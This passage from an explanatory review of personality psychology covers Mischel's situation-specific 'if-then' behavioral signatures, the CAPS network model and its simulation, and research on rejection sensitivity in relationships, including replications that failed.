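None of this shows that the profiles are illusory, but the evidence for them here comes only from troubled children over one summer. In 2004, Mischel called the camp findings perhaps the strongest evidence for stable signatures, and thought other studies were beginning to show that such patterns are typical of people in general.

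### Conscientious students at Carleton College

Mischel had already looked for consistency in a group without such problems. In a study published in 1982, he and Philip Peake followed 63 students at Carleton College, a small college in Minnesota, and recorded how conscientious they were in their daily lives. In a preliminary study, undergraduates at the college named the behaviors and settings they considered relevant to conscientiousness. Mischel and Peake then sampled behavior repeatedly over a semester in classrooms, dormitories, the library and other places. They also studied friendliness.

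The students' behavior varied widely across situations, much as the boys' had in Newcomb's study. A student could be more conscientious than most in one setting and distinctly less so in another. But in very similar situations, the students' behavior was fairly stable over the semester.

Mischel and Peake also tested Bem and Allen's proposal that people who consider themselves consistent really are more consistent. Mischel and Shoda report that students who saw themselves as consistently conscientious kept their rank from one situation to another no better than students who saw themselves as variable. Mischel and Peake found the same when they looked again at Bem and Allen's results. Seeing oneself as consistent was instead associated with behaving in the same way each time a particular kind of situation came up.

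This finding offered a possible explanation for what psychologists call the personality paradox. Most people are convinced that they and their friends have consistent characters, yet researchers who measure behavior across situations repeatedly find little consistency. Perhaps people are judging a different kind of consistency. A student who always prepares for seminars and never cleans her room may call herself consistent because she knows what she will do in each case, while a researcher comparing the two settings concludes that she is not.

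Shoda later reanalyzed the Carleton records to compare the students' if-then profiles. Average profile stability was close to .5 among students who considered themselves consistent and negligible among the others. Mischel and Shoda conclude that the intuition of consistency reflects a real regularity that psychologists had not been looking for, and so is neither paradoxical nor mistaken.

The reanalysis is not fully independent of the 1982 result. If a student behaves differently in the library and the dormitory but does much the same thing on every visit to each, the student's profile must also repeat. Students who thought themselves consistent were already known to be steadier within situations, so their profiles were likely to be steadier too. However, the reanalysis also removes each student's average level. A student who was equally conscientious everywhere would look steady within each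 situation but would have no stable profile shape once that average was removed.

### The argument over the Carleton results

Epstein, the leading advocate of averaging, answered Mischel and Peake the following year in *The stability of confusion* (1983). Funder and Bem also published replies in the same journal, *Psychological Review*, and Mischel and Peake answered all three.

Part of the disagreement was about what a researcher should average over. Epstein wanted to average conduct across the library, the dormitory and the classroom into a general score because he was interested in broad dispositions. Mischel and Peake were asking whether conduct in one of those settings predicts conduct in another, which a researcher cannot determine from a general score.

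For *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (1984), Ed Diener and Randy Larsen studied the same question by collecting reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions in their daily lives, about 84 per person. Single responses were rarely highly consistent, but average levels tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations, so the results again gave each side some support.

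They also found that the more stable responses were over time, the more consistent they tended to be across situations. This suggests that the two kinds of regularity are less separate than they appeared in Mischel and Peake's results from Carleton. A person whose responses agreed well between two situations was also likely to be consistent between other situations. That supports Bem and Allen's premise that some people are more consistent than others, even if asking people about their own consistency is a poor way to identify the consistent ones.

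Asking students how consistent they are may be a very poor way to group them. Greaner and Penner (1982), in *The Reliability and Validity of Bem and Allen's Measure of Cross-Situational Consistency*, had people answer questions of Bem and Allen's type twice, including questions about their consistency in academic behavior. The two sets of answers agreed only weakly. If the Carleton students' views of themselves were equally changeable, some of them would have been put in the other group if asked on a different day.

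This makes the exact figures less trustworthy, but it does not by itself explain the gap between the groups. Putting students in the wrong group at random usually makes two groups look more alike, so the true difference could be larger than Shoda found. Two other problems are more worrying. Each group contained only some of the 63 students, and the researchers tested a new hypothesis on records they had already studied closely. Repeating the study with new students would be more useful than analyzing the same records further.

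There is other evidence that self-rated consistency measures something real. Biesanz, West and Graziano cite several studies, including the Carleton study, in which self-rated consistency affected how closely people's descriptions of themselves matched others' descriptions of them, but they also mention a failure to replicate the effect.

### How observers read a profile

If people sense the stable patterns in their own behavior, they may notice such patterns in others too. Krahé (1992), in *Personality and social psychology*, observes that people who know someone well come to expect particular behavior in particular types of situation, and usually express these expectations with general labels such as "friendly." Such a label seems to leave out the situations, but the children and staff at the camp often mentioned them, as the remark about the boy's glasses shows. Mischel adds that the children's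 signatures corresponded to observers' impressions of the children.

Shoda, Mischel and Wright studied how if-then patterns affect judgments of character in *Intuitive interactionism in person perception* (1989), five years before the main camp analysis was published. Kammrath, Mendoza-Denton and Mischel examined the question further in three studies in *Incorporating If ... Then ... Personality Signatures in Person Perception* (2005).

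In the first study, people associated each of five common trait words, including "friendly" and "shy," with its own if-then pattern. Their idea of a trait included some situations where it would show and others where it would not. Someone who describes a guest as shy, for instance, may expect the guest to be silent among strangers and talkative with old friends, and would still use the word after hearing the guest chatter to a sister.

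In the second study, participants learned about a person's stable signature and used it to infer both motives and traits. Statistically, their judgments about traits depended on the motives they inferred. For example, an employee might be warm to managers and cold to junior colleagues. An observer who sees only the average might call this person moderately friendly, while one who sees the pattern might suspect that the employee wants a promotion and therefore judge the friendliness insincere. An employee with the reverse pattern would have the same average but would probably strike the observer as kind to people with little power and wary of authority.

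In their third study, Kammrath and colleagues examined the Big Five, the broad dimensions on which many psychologists compare people: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Observers again used if-then signatures to judge these traits. Research on average trait levels usually relies on Big Five ratings, so a rating that seems to measure only how agreeable someone is may partly reflect when and with whom that person is agreeable.

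Such experiments show how people use a pattern once they have noticed it, but not whether they notice the right patterns in everyday life or infer the real motives. A 1986 study by Epstein and Teraspulsky provides some evidence on accuracy. They asked people to estimate how strongly pairs of behaviors go together, using pairs from Newcomb's camp and from Carleton, where researchers had already measured the actual correlations. The estimates rose and fell with the measured values, so people have some idea of which behaviors predict each other.

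## The network of thoughts and feelings that CAPS proposes

An if-then profile describes what a person does but doesn't explain why. Child 9 at the summer camp was far more aggressive than the other children after a warning from an adult. The child may have found warnings humiliating, or may have wanted to look tough in front of friends. CAPS is Mischel and Shoda's network model of the kind of mind that could produce such patterns. They first called it the cognitive-affective personality system, and by 2004 Mischel had changed "personality" to "processing."

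The idea of a network came from cognitive science, where researchers were moving from models in which the mind carries out one instruction after another, like a conventional computer program, to models in which many simple units act on each other at once. Mischel and Shoda applied it to whole thoughts and feelings. A link in CAPS means only that one thought or feeling tends to set off or suppress another. It does not stand for a nerve fiber, and two thoughts or feelings may use the same brain cells in different patterns.

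### Five types of unit

In 1973 Mischel proposed describing people by how they interpret events, what they expect, what they value, what they can do and how they regulate themselves. The 1995 list keeps most of this but gives feelings their own category. By then there was considerable evidence that emotional reactions, such as those to a face, can arise almost at once and outside awareness. Moods also change how people interpret information. Someone already in a bad mood who hears of a failure may become far more discouraged than the news warrants.

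Mischel and Shoda call the network's elements cognitive-affective units. The examples in the table below concern a patient waiting for medical test results.

| Type of unit | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encodings | Categories for oneself, other people, events and situations | Seeing the tests as a threat to one's health |
| Expectancies and beliefs | What the social world is like, what an action will lead to, what one can achieve | Believing that the outcome is beyond one's control |
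| Affects | Feelings, emotions and bodily reactions | Anxiety |
| Goals and values | Outcomes and feelings that one wants or wants to avoid, and long-term projects | Wanting to stay well enough to raise a child |
| Competencies and self-regulatory plans | What one is able to do, and strategies for organizing actions and managing feelings | Planning to let the doctor's call go unanswered |

### From a situation to a behavior

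The example of the waiting patient comes from Mischel and Shoda, except for the goal and the unanswered call. The patient first notices certain features of the situation, which activate anxiety and the thought of a health threat at the same time. The anxiety makes the patient look for more signs of danger, which strengthens the sense of threat. This sense of threat activates the belief that the situation is uncontrollable, which increases the anxiety and leads the patient to expect a bad result. The anxiety and this expectation together activate defensive plans, which the patient acts on. These events overlap in time, and several feed back into earlier ones.

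Links can also be negative. In another patient, trust in the doctor might suppress anxiety and stop the loop before it builds up. A given feature of a situation activates some units, inhibits others and leaves the rest unaffected.

People can differ at the first step, in how they interpret an event. An adolescent who has milk spilled on him in the cafeteria line may take it as teasing, while another would see an accident. Mischel and Shoda also imagine a woman who becomes irritated when she thinks people are ignoring her, and a man who is happier alone and dislikes hearing personal stories. She is irritated and he is content where people rarely start personal conversations, and the reverse is true where they often do, although the two may be equally irritable on average.

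Experiments with 4-year-olds who had to wait for a treat support this part of the model. When the researchers got children to think about a pretzel's crunchy, salty taste, the children wanted it immediately and found it extremely hard to keep waiting, but waiting was easy when they thought of pretzels as little logs. Since the pretzels were the same, the difference must have come from how the children thought about them. However, this finding is about children in general and doesn't show whether each child has a stable network of his or her own.

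What people do affects the situations they meet next, so the last step leads back to the first. Mischel and Shoda describe how differently three children might experience the same camp. One is involved in everything, and other people approach, praise, warn and tease her more than most. Another has little contact with anyone. The third is constantly bullied by other children but rarely deals with adults. If such differences last, a person has a stable profile of the situations they encounter as well as a profile of reactions to them. The camp researchers' rates isolate the reactions but leave out how often each situation arose.

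### Accessibility and organization

Most models of social thinking at the time explained individual differences by accessibility, or how readily a thought or feeling becomes active. One woman may easily think of herself as a mother in many different settings, while another rarely does. Some people are quick to take an ambiguous remark as an insult.

Mischel and Shoda kept accessibility as one source of differences between people and added a second, the organization of the links among thoughts and feelings. Suppose two patients are equally quick to see a medical test as a threat. In one, that thought triggers the belief that nothing will help, and the patient avoids the doctor, while in the other it triggers a plan to find out more, and the patient phones the clinic. A researcher who measured only how quickly each patient saw the test as a threat would find no difference between them.

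The distinction between the accessibility of units and the links among them matters to the dispute over traits. A person who differs from others only in the accessibility of one unit will probably show more of the related behavior wherever the situation allows it, much as a single trait with uneven loadings would predict. Differences in the links can more easily produce profiles that cross, like those of Maya and Leo, which had opposite shapes but the same average aggression. Mischel and Shoda expect both genes and early learning to influence the links. If they are right, relatives should resemble each other in the shapes of their profiles as well as in their average levels. Researchers could test this with twins.

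### The system and its momentary state

The network's links make up its structure, and Mischel and Shoda call its pattern of activation at any one moment the personality state. The state changes all the time. Mischel gives the example of a holiday visit, where the "self" active with one's mother differs from the one active with one's partner on the drive home. The structure stays much the same unless learning, development or a biochemical change alters it. A change in someone's behavior is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a change in personality.

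The state depends on more than the outward situation. A person can meet the same colleague in the same office on two mornings and react differently because of a mood or a memory. People can also set off their own reactions by brooding over a past event or imagining a future one. Mischel and Shoda conclude that nobody could predict behavior perfectly from the external situation alone. Some of what the camp researchers had to treat as noise may have come from such inner states, but showing this would require measuring the state before the behavior.

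The distinction also matters for therapy. A man who regularly explodes at authority figures can avoid them for a month without losing the links that produce the explosions. Mischel and Shoda doubt that venting the anger in a therapist's office helps, because activating the links again may strengthen them. They think he has to learn to interpret such encounters differently.

### A simulation of 100 people

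To show that such a network could produce signatures, Mischel and Shoda wrote a program that simulated 100 people in 15 situations. They defined the situations by six features, which they numbered but gave no meaning. Each situation contained a different pair of features, so the 15 situations covered every possible pair.

Each simulated person had four mediating units, which stood for thoughts and feelings, and a fifth unit for friendly behavior. Twenty-four weights set how strongly each feature activated or inhibited each mediating unit, and four more set how strongly each mediating unit promoted or inhibited friendliness. The program drew all 28 weights at random for each person, from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and then kept them fixed. In every situation it followed the same steps:

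1. For each mediating unit, add the weights from the two features that are present.
2. Switch the unit on if the total is positive, and off if it is negative.
3. Add the friendliness weights of all the units that are on.
4. Add a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, to represent unpredictable influences.

Mischel and Shoda published the weights for one simulated person, Person 1. The table shows what happens in two of this person's situations.

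| Person 1 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from feature 2 | −0.06 | −0.62 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| Weight from feature 3 | 0.31 | −0.38 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Total with features 2 and 3 | 0.25 (on) | −1.00 (off) | 0.18 (on) | 0.07 (on) |
| Weight from feature 1 | −0.29 | 0.06 | −0.56 | 0.24 |
| Weight from feature 5 | −0.42 | 1.28 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Total with features 1 and 5 | −0.71 (off) | 1.34 (on) | −0.46 (off) | 0.09 (on) |
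| Weight on friendliness | 0.20 | −0.56 | 1.07 | 0.55 |

In a situation with features 2 and 3, units 1, 3 and 4 are on, and the friendliness unit receives 0.20 + 1.07 + 0.55 = 1.82. In a situation with features 1 and 5, only units 2 and 4 are on, and the friendliness unit receives −0.56 + 0.55 = −0.01. Person 1 is therefore very friendly in the first situation and neutral in the second, although the 28 weights are the same in both.

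Feature 5 switches on unit 2 in every situation that contains it, and unit 2 inhibits friendliness. If feature 5 were an offer of help from a stranger, an observer might call unit 2 suspicion. Before noise is added, Person 1's friendliness averages 0.52 in the five situations with feature 5 and 1.16 in the other ten. A feature's effect can also depend on which other feature is present. Person 1's friendliness is 1.82 when feature 6 occurs with feature 3 but −0.01 when it occurs with feature 1, so an observer can predict little from feature 6 alone.

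The program put each person through the 15 situations twice, with new noise each time, and correlated the two profiles. Person 1's scores before noise have a variance of about .435 across the situations, and the noise has a variance of .09. The expected profile stability is .435 / (.435 + .09) = .83, which matches the figure Mischel and Shoda report for this person. The average stability over all 100 people was .66, and 90 of them had a stability above .20. With noise alone, about 24 would have been above .20.

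Person 5's profile stability was only .13, although this person's weights were as fixed as Person 1's. An unstable profile therefore does not prove that the personality is unstable. Since everyone received the same amount of noise, the low figure probably means that Person 5 behaved much the same way in every situation, leaving little shape in the profile to detect.

The simulated people also differed consistently across runs in their average friendliness, although no unit represented a general tendency to be friendly. Person 1's average was 0.95 before noise, while the average for the whole group should be close to zero. Much of Person 1's friendliness came from unit 4, which was on in 14 of the 15 situations. The unit worked almost like a trait in this person, but in someone else it might be off most of the time or inhibit friendliness.

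### What the simulation proves

Each simulated person's behavior varied across situations although the underlying network never changed. This refutes some critics' argument that if people had stable personalities, their behavior would be consistent across situations. The simulation also shows that stable differences in average behavior need not come from a part of the mind that corresponds to a trait. Both results concern only what is possible, and they would hold even if no human had such a network.

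Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, argue that a pattern in data can rule out some theories without identifying the true one. A single trait with uneven loadings also produces stable profiles, so the simulation gives no reason to prefer CAPS to that explanation. They also recommend expressing verbal theories as mathematics or computer programs, because it is hard to judge by intuition what a theory implies.

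Mischel and Shoda report that the correlations between situations in the 1995 program were positive on average, but they don't give the figure. The program's rules imply a value of about .50. In any one situation, the network contributes .50 to the expected variance between people and noise contributes .09, for a total of .59. The expected covariance (the variance two situations share) is .33 for situations with a feature in common and .25 for those without one. Dividing by .59 gives correlations of .56 and .42, which average about .50 over all pairs of situations. That is more than twice the usual figure for Hartshorne and May's honesty tests.

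The simulated people were so consistent largely because of the on-off rule. A unit that is off contributes nothing, so people whose units mostly promote friendliness tend to be friendly everywhere. If an inhibited unit instead counted as −1 and pushed behavior the opposite way, the expected correlation between situations would fall to about .17, and expected profile stability would be about .90. Mischel and Shoda write that other threshold rules gave essentially the same results, and both figures remain positive here. But the two sides in the person-situation debate disagreed about the relative importance of average levels and profile shapes, which in the simulation depends heavily on how inhibited units are coded.

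The average stability of .66 isn't informative about real people either, because its size depends on how much noise Mischel and Shoda added, as they acknowledge. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise would lower the expected stability to below .40.

The program also omits much of the theory. Its four mediating units never act on one another, although Mischel and Shoda consider the relationships among thoughts and feelings the core of personality. As a result, nothing in the program resembles the loop between threat and anxiety in the waiting patient. A simulated person's behavior also has no effect on the next situation.

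Shoda, LeeTiernan and Mischel (2002) filled part of this gap in *Personality as a Dynamical System* with a parallel constraint satisfaction network, in which units influence each other. Two units with a positive link tend to be active together, while two with a negative link suppress each other. The units keep adjusting until they settle into a stable pattern, called an attractor state because the network can reach it from many starting points.

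In these simulations, the situations fell into groups, and all the situations in a group led to the same attractor state. This suggests how a man could come to react the same way to criticism at the bowling alley and at the office. It also suggests that people with different networks would group situations differently, which is a problem for any study that uses one set of categories for everyone, as the camp study did.

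### Specifying the units in advance

The model's main weakness is the freedom to choose its units, because a network with enough of them can reproduce any profile. For example, a researcher could give a person one mediating unit for each of the 15 simulated situations, with weights of 1 for the two features in that situation and −1.5 for the other four. Each unit would then be on in its own situation, where its total is 2, and off in all the others, where its total is −0.5 or lower. The researcher could then choose the 15 friendliness weights to match any 15 scores, including random ones.

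Researchers risk inventing explanations after the fact. Either humiliation or a wish to look tough would explain Child 9's reaction to warnings. A warning that nobody else can hear could help distinguish the two, because it should matter much less to a child who is performing for friends. Unless someone tests such a prediction, naming the units adds little to the description of the profile.

Mischel and Shoda also expect some people to lack a clear profile. These people may lack the skills to adapt their behavior, they may have a disorder, such as psychotic delusions, that makes their reactions much the same everywhere, or the situations may not differ in ways that matter to them. These exceptions are plausible, but a researcher who found no signature could cite any of them to defend the theory.

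Mischel and Shoda argue that each area of behavior needs its own map. To study how women respond to information about their breast cancer risk, for example, researchers would first map the expectations, feelings, values and strategies that such information is likely to activate, and how these might influence each other. This map limits the explanations they can offer later. They would then look for the links that distinguish one woman, or one type of person, from others. Mischel and Shoda cite work of this kind on breast cancer and on people who are especially sensitive to rejection.

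This makes particular applications of CAPS testable, since a map can be wrong. CAPS itself is harder to test, because a researcher whose map fails can draw another and keep the general model. Mischel seemed to accept this in 2004, when he described CAPS as a "meta-theory" meant to invite questions about how the specific parts work. If CAPS is a meta-theory in this sense, the evidence for it depends on how well the maps predict behavior.

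Andersen, Tuskeviciute and colleagues (2016), who are sympathetic to CAPS, write in *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves* that it offers "relatively little guidance" about what its units contain. They propose that the network includes memories of important people, such as a parent, a sibling or a former partner, and of what one is like with each of them. When a new acquaintance resembles one of these people, memories of that relationship become active and affect how the person treats the acquaintance.

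In one example, a new colleague shares your beloved older brother's taste for mystery novels and his booming laugh. You like him at once, and you doubt yourself when you disagree with him, though not when you disagree with other colleagues. Neither a general trait of insecurity nor being at work would explain why this happens only with him.

This version makes testable predictions, because researchers can find out what the brother is like before the new colleague appears. One is that people will falsely remember learning things about a newcomer that they know only about the person he resembles. Andersen and colleagues report that experiments have found this effect, that a similar face can be enough to cause it, and that it can last for weeks. They do not claim that past relationships explain all the variation in people's behavior, and note that this research has not yet examined how broad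 traits affect the process.

In *The Virtual Personalities Neural Network Model*, Read, Brown and colleagues (2018) instead built a network around a general list of human motives. One group of units represents things people seek, such as friendship, status and sex, and another represents things they avoid, such as injury and rejection. How active a motive becomes depends on the strength of a relevant cue in the situation multiplied by the strength of a relevant bodily state. For example, if the smell of food has a strength of 0.8, it produces a desire to eat of 0.72 when hunger is at 0.9 but only 0.08 when hunger is at 0.1.

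Motives then compete within each group, and the winners activate possible behaviors, which also compete. Eating, for example, removes the food and reduces hunger, so the network receives different input at the next step. The 1995 program had no such feedback. The simulated people differ in their general sensitivity to rewards and threats, the usual strength of each motive, and what they have learned to associate with particular cues.

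Read and colleagues report that models of this kind reproduce the large swings in one individual's behavior over time and across situations. When they compared many simulated people statistically, they also found broad dimensions resembling the Big Five. A network of motives can therefore produce both the variation that interested Mischel and the dimensions that trait psychologists measure. However, those dimensions are less surprising because the researchers drew on studies of the structure of personality tests when they designed the model, and its reward and threat systems correspond roughly to extraversion and neuroticism. A harder test would be to fit such a network to part of one real person's record and see whether it predicted that person's behavior in situations the record did not include.

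## Rejection sensitivity as a tested if-then disposition

CAPS is hard to test until someone specifies which thoughts and feelings are involved. In *Implications of Rejection Sensitivity for Intimate Relationships* (1996), Geraldine Downey and Scott Feldman did this for people who fear rejection. They describe rejection-sensitive people as those who anxiously expect rejection, readily perceive it and overreact to it. These people fear rejection by those who matter to them, such as a partner, a parent or a close friend. Downey and Feldman treat social anxiety, in which a person mainly dreads making a bad impression on strangers, as a separate problem.

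### From an ambiguous cue to hostility

Suppose a man at a party sees his girlfriend absorbed in conversation with someone else. He already half expects her to tire of him, so he is watching for signs of it and takes the conversation as one. He feels anxious, then angry. He notices that she doesn't look up when he walks past, and on the way home he accuses her of ignoring him. Another man in the same situation assumes his girlfriend has run into an old colleague and goes to get a drink.

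Downey and Feldman trace the first man's expectation to childhood. When parents repeatedly respond to a child's needs with rejection, the child learns to expect it from anyone close and to care a great deal about avoiding it. In an adult relationship, the resulting accusations may drive a partner away, which confirms the expectation.

The same fear can make him unusually caring. While he still hopes his girlfriend will accept him, pleasing her is the obvious way to avoid losing her. In the first weeks he may remember everything she tells him, cancel his own plans to suit hers and keep quiet when he disagrees. His signature would then be that he is more considerate than most men if acceptance seems possible, but more hostile than most if she seems to be withdrawing.

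In CAPS, the man's kindness and anger are equally genuine, because the same expectation of rejection and the same wish to be accepted produce both. A friend who saw both might still decide that the kindness was an act and that the anger revealed his real character.

### A questionnaire about expectations

Downey and Feldman's questionnaire measures only the first part of this chain. They interviewed 20 undergraduates about 30 imagined situations, kept 18 of them and gave the resulting questionnaire to 584 students. In each situation the student asks something of another person, for example by asking a friend for a big favor or calling a boyfriend or girlfriend after a bitter argument. The student rates from 1 to 6 how anxious they would be about the answer, and how likely the other person would be to accept. The score for a situation is

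anxiety × (7 − expected acceptance)

and the total is the average over all 18. A student who gives anxiety a 5 and acceptance a 2 scores 5 × 5 = 25. A student who is just as anxious but rates acceptance at 6 scores only 5, and so does one who expects a refusal (a 2 for acceptance) but hardly minds (a 1 for anxiety). The average student scored 9.66, and students' scores correlated .78 with their scores four months later.

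None of the questions is about whether the student gets angry or sees insults everywhere, so if high scorers turn out to do these things, the researchers have learned something new.

### Ambiguous rejection in the laboratory

In Downey and Feldman's first experiment, each of 47 students had a friendly ten-minute conversation with a stranger of the opposite sex, who was secretly working with the researchers. The students expected a second conversation. The experimenter told half of them that the stranger did not want to continue, without explaining why, and told the others that there was not enough time for one.

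Students with higher scores felt more rejected after the unexplained refusal, but not after hearing that time had run out. The difference was modest, since a student one standard deviation higher in rejection sensitivity would report an increase in feelings of rejection about 0.2 points larger on a scale from 0 to 3, based on the published coefficients. The experimenter, who did not know the students' scores, also rated how upset or confused they looked. Among students who had heard the refusal, these ratings correlated .52 with rejection sensitivity. One sensitive student worried about having bored the stranger, while a less sensitive one thought the stranger might have been in a rush.

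The experiment supports the link from an ambiguous cue to a feeling of rejection, but not the last link, to hostility. The experimenter rated none of the students as angry, and the students' own reports of anger did not show the same pattern. A brief meeting with a stranger may matter too little to provoke hostility.

*Rejection Sensitivity as an Interpersonal Vulnerability* (Pietrzak, Downey and Ayduk, 2005) describes a later experiment on the body's response to threat. Researchers played sudden bursts of noise while participants looked at artworks, and measured how strongly they blinked. Rejection-sensitive people blinked harder than usual when the artwork suggested rejection, but not when it suggested acceptance or was pleasant or unpleasant for reasons unrelated to other people. A general tendency to be jumpy would have affected their responses to the other artworks too.

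### Hostility between partners

To study people with more at stake, Downey and Feldman identified 73 first-year students who had started a relationship after filling in the questionnaire. About four months after the first survey, the students said whether they would feel that a partner was hurting them on purpose if the partner became cool and distant, was intolerant of something they did, or spent less time with them. Rejection sensitivity correlated .39 with assuming hurtful intent. Because the students had completed the questionnaire before the relationship began, the new partner's unkindness could not have caused their high scores. However, the students were only predicting how they would react to imagined events.

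Downey and Feldman then studied 80 couples who had been together for an average of 17 months. Rejection-sensitive people of both sexes worried more that their partners wanted to leave, even after controlling for the partners' own commitment. Men whose girlfriends were rejection-sensitive reported more hostility from them (.26) and less emotional support. Women whose boyfriends were rejection-sensitive reported more jealousy (.22), but not significantly more hostility. Downey and Feldman had not expected this difference. The reports covered how often partners behaved in these ways over the past month, but not what had happened just before each instance.

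*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy in Close Relationships* (Downey, Freitas and colleagues, 1998) combined couples' daily diaries with laboratory observations of couples discussing a conflict. Relationships that included a highly rejection-sensitive person were more likely to break up. After conflicts in daily life, the partners of rejection-sensitive women were more rejecting than the partners of other women. In the laboratory, rejection-sensitive women's negative behavior during the discussion helped explain why their partners were more rejecting afterward. The researchers did not find this process in rejection-sensitive men, so the idea that expecting rejection brings it about has good support only for women.

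The clearest if-then result comes from another diary study of dating couples, published in 1999 and summarized by Pietrzak and colleagues. When rejection-sensitive women felt rejected by their partners on one day, they were more hostile the next. Among women low in rejection sensitivity, the chance of a conflict did not depend on whether they had felt rejected. In a related experiment, rejection-sensitive women pronounced hostile words faster after words about rejection flashed on a screen, which suggests that they closely associate rejection with hostility.

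### How self-control weakens the link

In a network, the connection between feeling rejected and lashing out should depend on what else becomes active. Ayduk, Mendoza-Denton and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Regulating the Interpersonal Self* with children who had taken part in experiments like the one with the pretzels, where waiting earned them a better treat. The first study reassessed Stanford preschoolers 20 years later, and the second used comparable measures with low-income, minority children in middle school.

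Rejection-sensitive people who had been good at waiting had fewer of the usual problems, such as aggression, rejection by peers, low self-worth and drug use. Pietrzak and colleagues suggest that the skill is control over attention. A child who can stop thinking about how a pretzel tastes may later be able to stop thinking about a partner's cold tone and remember that the partner has an exam the next day.

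In the Columbia News interview *Psychology Professor Geraldine Downey Researches the Impact of Rejection*, Downey put the finding more strongly, saying that people with good self-control "don't show the negative effects." The 2005 account describes relatively few negative effects and notes that the data did not establish which mental process protected people. Children who wait well may also have other advantages, such as a calmer home. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to improve people's control over their attention and see whether their reactions to rejection changed.

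Even so, the result suggests that a rejection-sensitivity score doesn't correspond to a fixed level of hostility, because two people can fear rejection equally and behave very differently when they perceive it.

### Weaker results in daily life

Laboratories other than Downey's have also linked rejection sensitivity to relationship problems. Mishra and Allen (2023), in *Rejection sensitivity and romantic relationships*, combined 60 studies with 16,955 participants. More rejection-sensitive people reported less satisfaction and closeness, more conflict and jealousy, and more self-silencing, which means hiding one's opinions and feelings to protect a relationship. They were also more likely to commit and to suffer partner violence. These associations concern people's general levels of each problem, so we can learn little from them about which situations set the problems off.

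A more demanding test went against the theory. Richter, Kouri and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection in romantic relationships*, followed 149 couples who were expecting their first child. Four times a day for a week, each partner reported their mood, whether they had felt rejected or mistreated, and whether the other had been aloof. Richter and colleagues registered their study plan publicly while still collecting data, which makes it harder to adjust a hypothesis to fit the results. They predicted that rejection-sensitive people would react more strongly to interactions they saw as negative and take longer to recover. They found neither effect, even in couples where both partners were rejection-sensitive.

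The analysis started from interactions that people already saw as negative, so it could not show whether rejection-sensitive people see more of them. It also measured feelings, not hostile acts. Richter and colleagues suggest that some participants may have suppressed their emotions, and that a sample with higher rejection sensitivity might give a different result. The couples had been together for almost seven years on average, so the sample may have missed many people whose fears drive partners away. But the study did test one part of the definition, that rejection-sensitive people overreact emotionally to perceived rejection, and found no sign that they do.

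Long-term studies also disagree. In *To Accept or Reject?*, Hafen, Spilker and colleagues (2014) followed 180 adolescents and found that those who were more rejection-sensitive at 16 were less likely to have a partner at 22. Those who did have partners behaved more negatively toward them while researchers watched. In *The long arm of rejection sensitivity and young adults' romantic relationships*, Shulman and Yonatan-Leus report that their earlier study followed adolescents from 16 to 23 and found that initial rejection sensitivity had only a minor effect on the quality of later relationships. A decrease in rejection sensitivity over those years was more informative, since it was associated with better relationships.

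### Evidence for the caring half

Researchers have studied the hostile half of the signature much more often than the caring half. In 1996 Downey and Feldman based their account of early devotion on clinical writing rather than measurements. Pietrzak and colleagues describe about fifteen studies, mostly by their own group. About ten concern perceptions of rejection or the accompanying distress and hostility, and about five concern efforts to please. None followed the same people from eager devotion to hostility, and Pietrzak and colleagues write only that rejection-sensitive people "are presumed" to enter relationships eager and enthusiastic.

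The most relevant of the five is an experiment with invented Internet groups. Rejection-sensitive students were more willing to do menial tasks for a group after lukewarm emails from its members than after clearly rejecting ones. In a follow-up, they changed the attitudes they expressed to fit in with a group. Both results match the prediction that rejection-sensitive people will try to please others while acceptance is still possible, but Pietrzak and colleagues list the data as unpublished.

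Other experiments suggest that some rejection-sensitive people keep their distance instead. In *Effects of rejection intensity and rejection sensitivity on social approach behavior*, Schaan, Schulz and colleagues (2020) assigned 121 women to inclusion, moderate rejection or severe rejection. Each woman then worked with a stranger on a cooperative task that involved touch. Rejection-sensitive women sought less physical contact, even though the stranger offered another chance of acceptance. *Social exclusion increases interpersonal distance through need threat* cites several more studies in which rejection-sensitive people withdrew after exclusion. Touching a stranger may feel too risky to use as a way to please them. But if both devotion and avoidance count as ways of preventing rejection, the theory needs to predict who will do which.

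### Is it only a narrower trait?

A trait psychologist could object that rejection sensitivity is itself a trait. The questionnaire averages answers over 18 situations and ranks everyone on the result, and the ranking is fairly stable. This is Epstein's method applied to a narrower topic. The questionnaire's internal reliability is .83, which by the Spearman-Brown formula implies an average correlation of only about .21 between scores for two situations. That is close to the figure for Hartshorne and May's honesty tests.

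The objection is correct that, as a measure, the questionnaire is a trait scale. Downey and Feldman reply that its score predicted distress after an unexplained refusal but not after a shortage of time. The score also added to what could be predicted from neuroticism, a general tendency toward negative emotion. Among the 52 new partners who had completed a neuroticism test, rejection sensitivity correlated .35 with assuming hurtful intent, and .34 after controlling for neuroticism. Neuroticism itself correlated only .06 with that assumption.

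But a single trait whose loadings vary across situations would also predict behavior only in some of them. Suppose rejection sensitivity correlates .30 with hostility when a partner is cold and zero when the partner is warm. A trait psychologist can call this a narrow trait that needs a trigger, and most of the evidence on hostility fits this pattern.

In the full signature, rejection-sensitive people are also kinder than others when a partner is warm, so the second correlation should instead be negative, perhaps −.30. If the two situations were equally common and behavior varied equally in both, rejection sensitivity would then be unrelated to average hostility. One dimension could still describe these differences, but it would not be a general tendency to be hostile or kind. In the established couples, though, rejection-sensitive women were more hostile on average, so any extra kindness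 did not cancel out the hostility.

One diary study did find a pattern that crosses in this way, though in enjoyment rather than behavior. Bayer, Triệu and colleagues (2021), in *Rejection sensitivity and interaction quality in everyday life*, collected 7,755 reports from 108 people over two weeks. According to PsyPost's *New study provides insight into how sensitivity to rejection shapes daily social interactions*, the researchers expected rejection-sensitive people to see their interactions more negatively overall, but found that they did not. Compared with others, rejection-sensitive people enjoyed time with close friends and family more and time with distant acquaintances less, and the two differences roughly canceled out.

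## Later measurements of how differently people react to the same situations

Rejection sensitivity concerns one fear and the situations that provoke it. Measuring how much people's reactions differ in general requires many people, many situations and a way to tell lasting differences from chance. The camp team did this by having observers follow children for six weeks. Most other researchers have relied on self-reports, which are easier to collect but harder to interpret.

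### Anxiety in imagined situations

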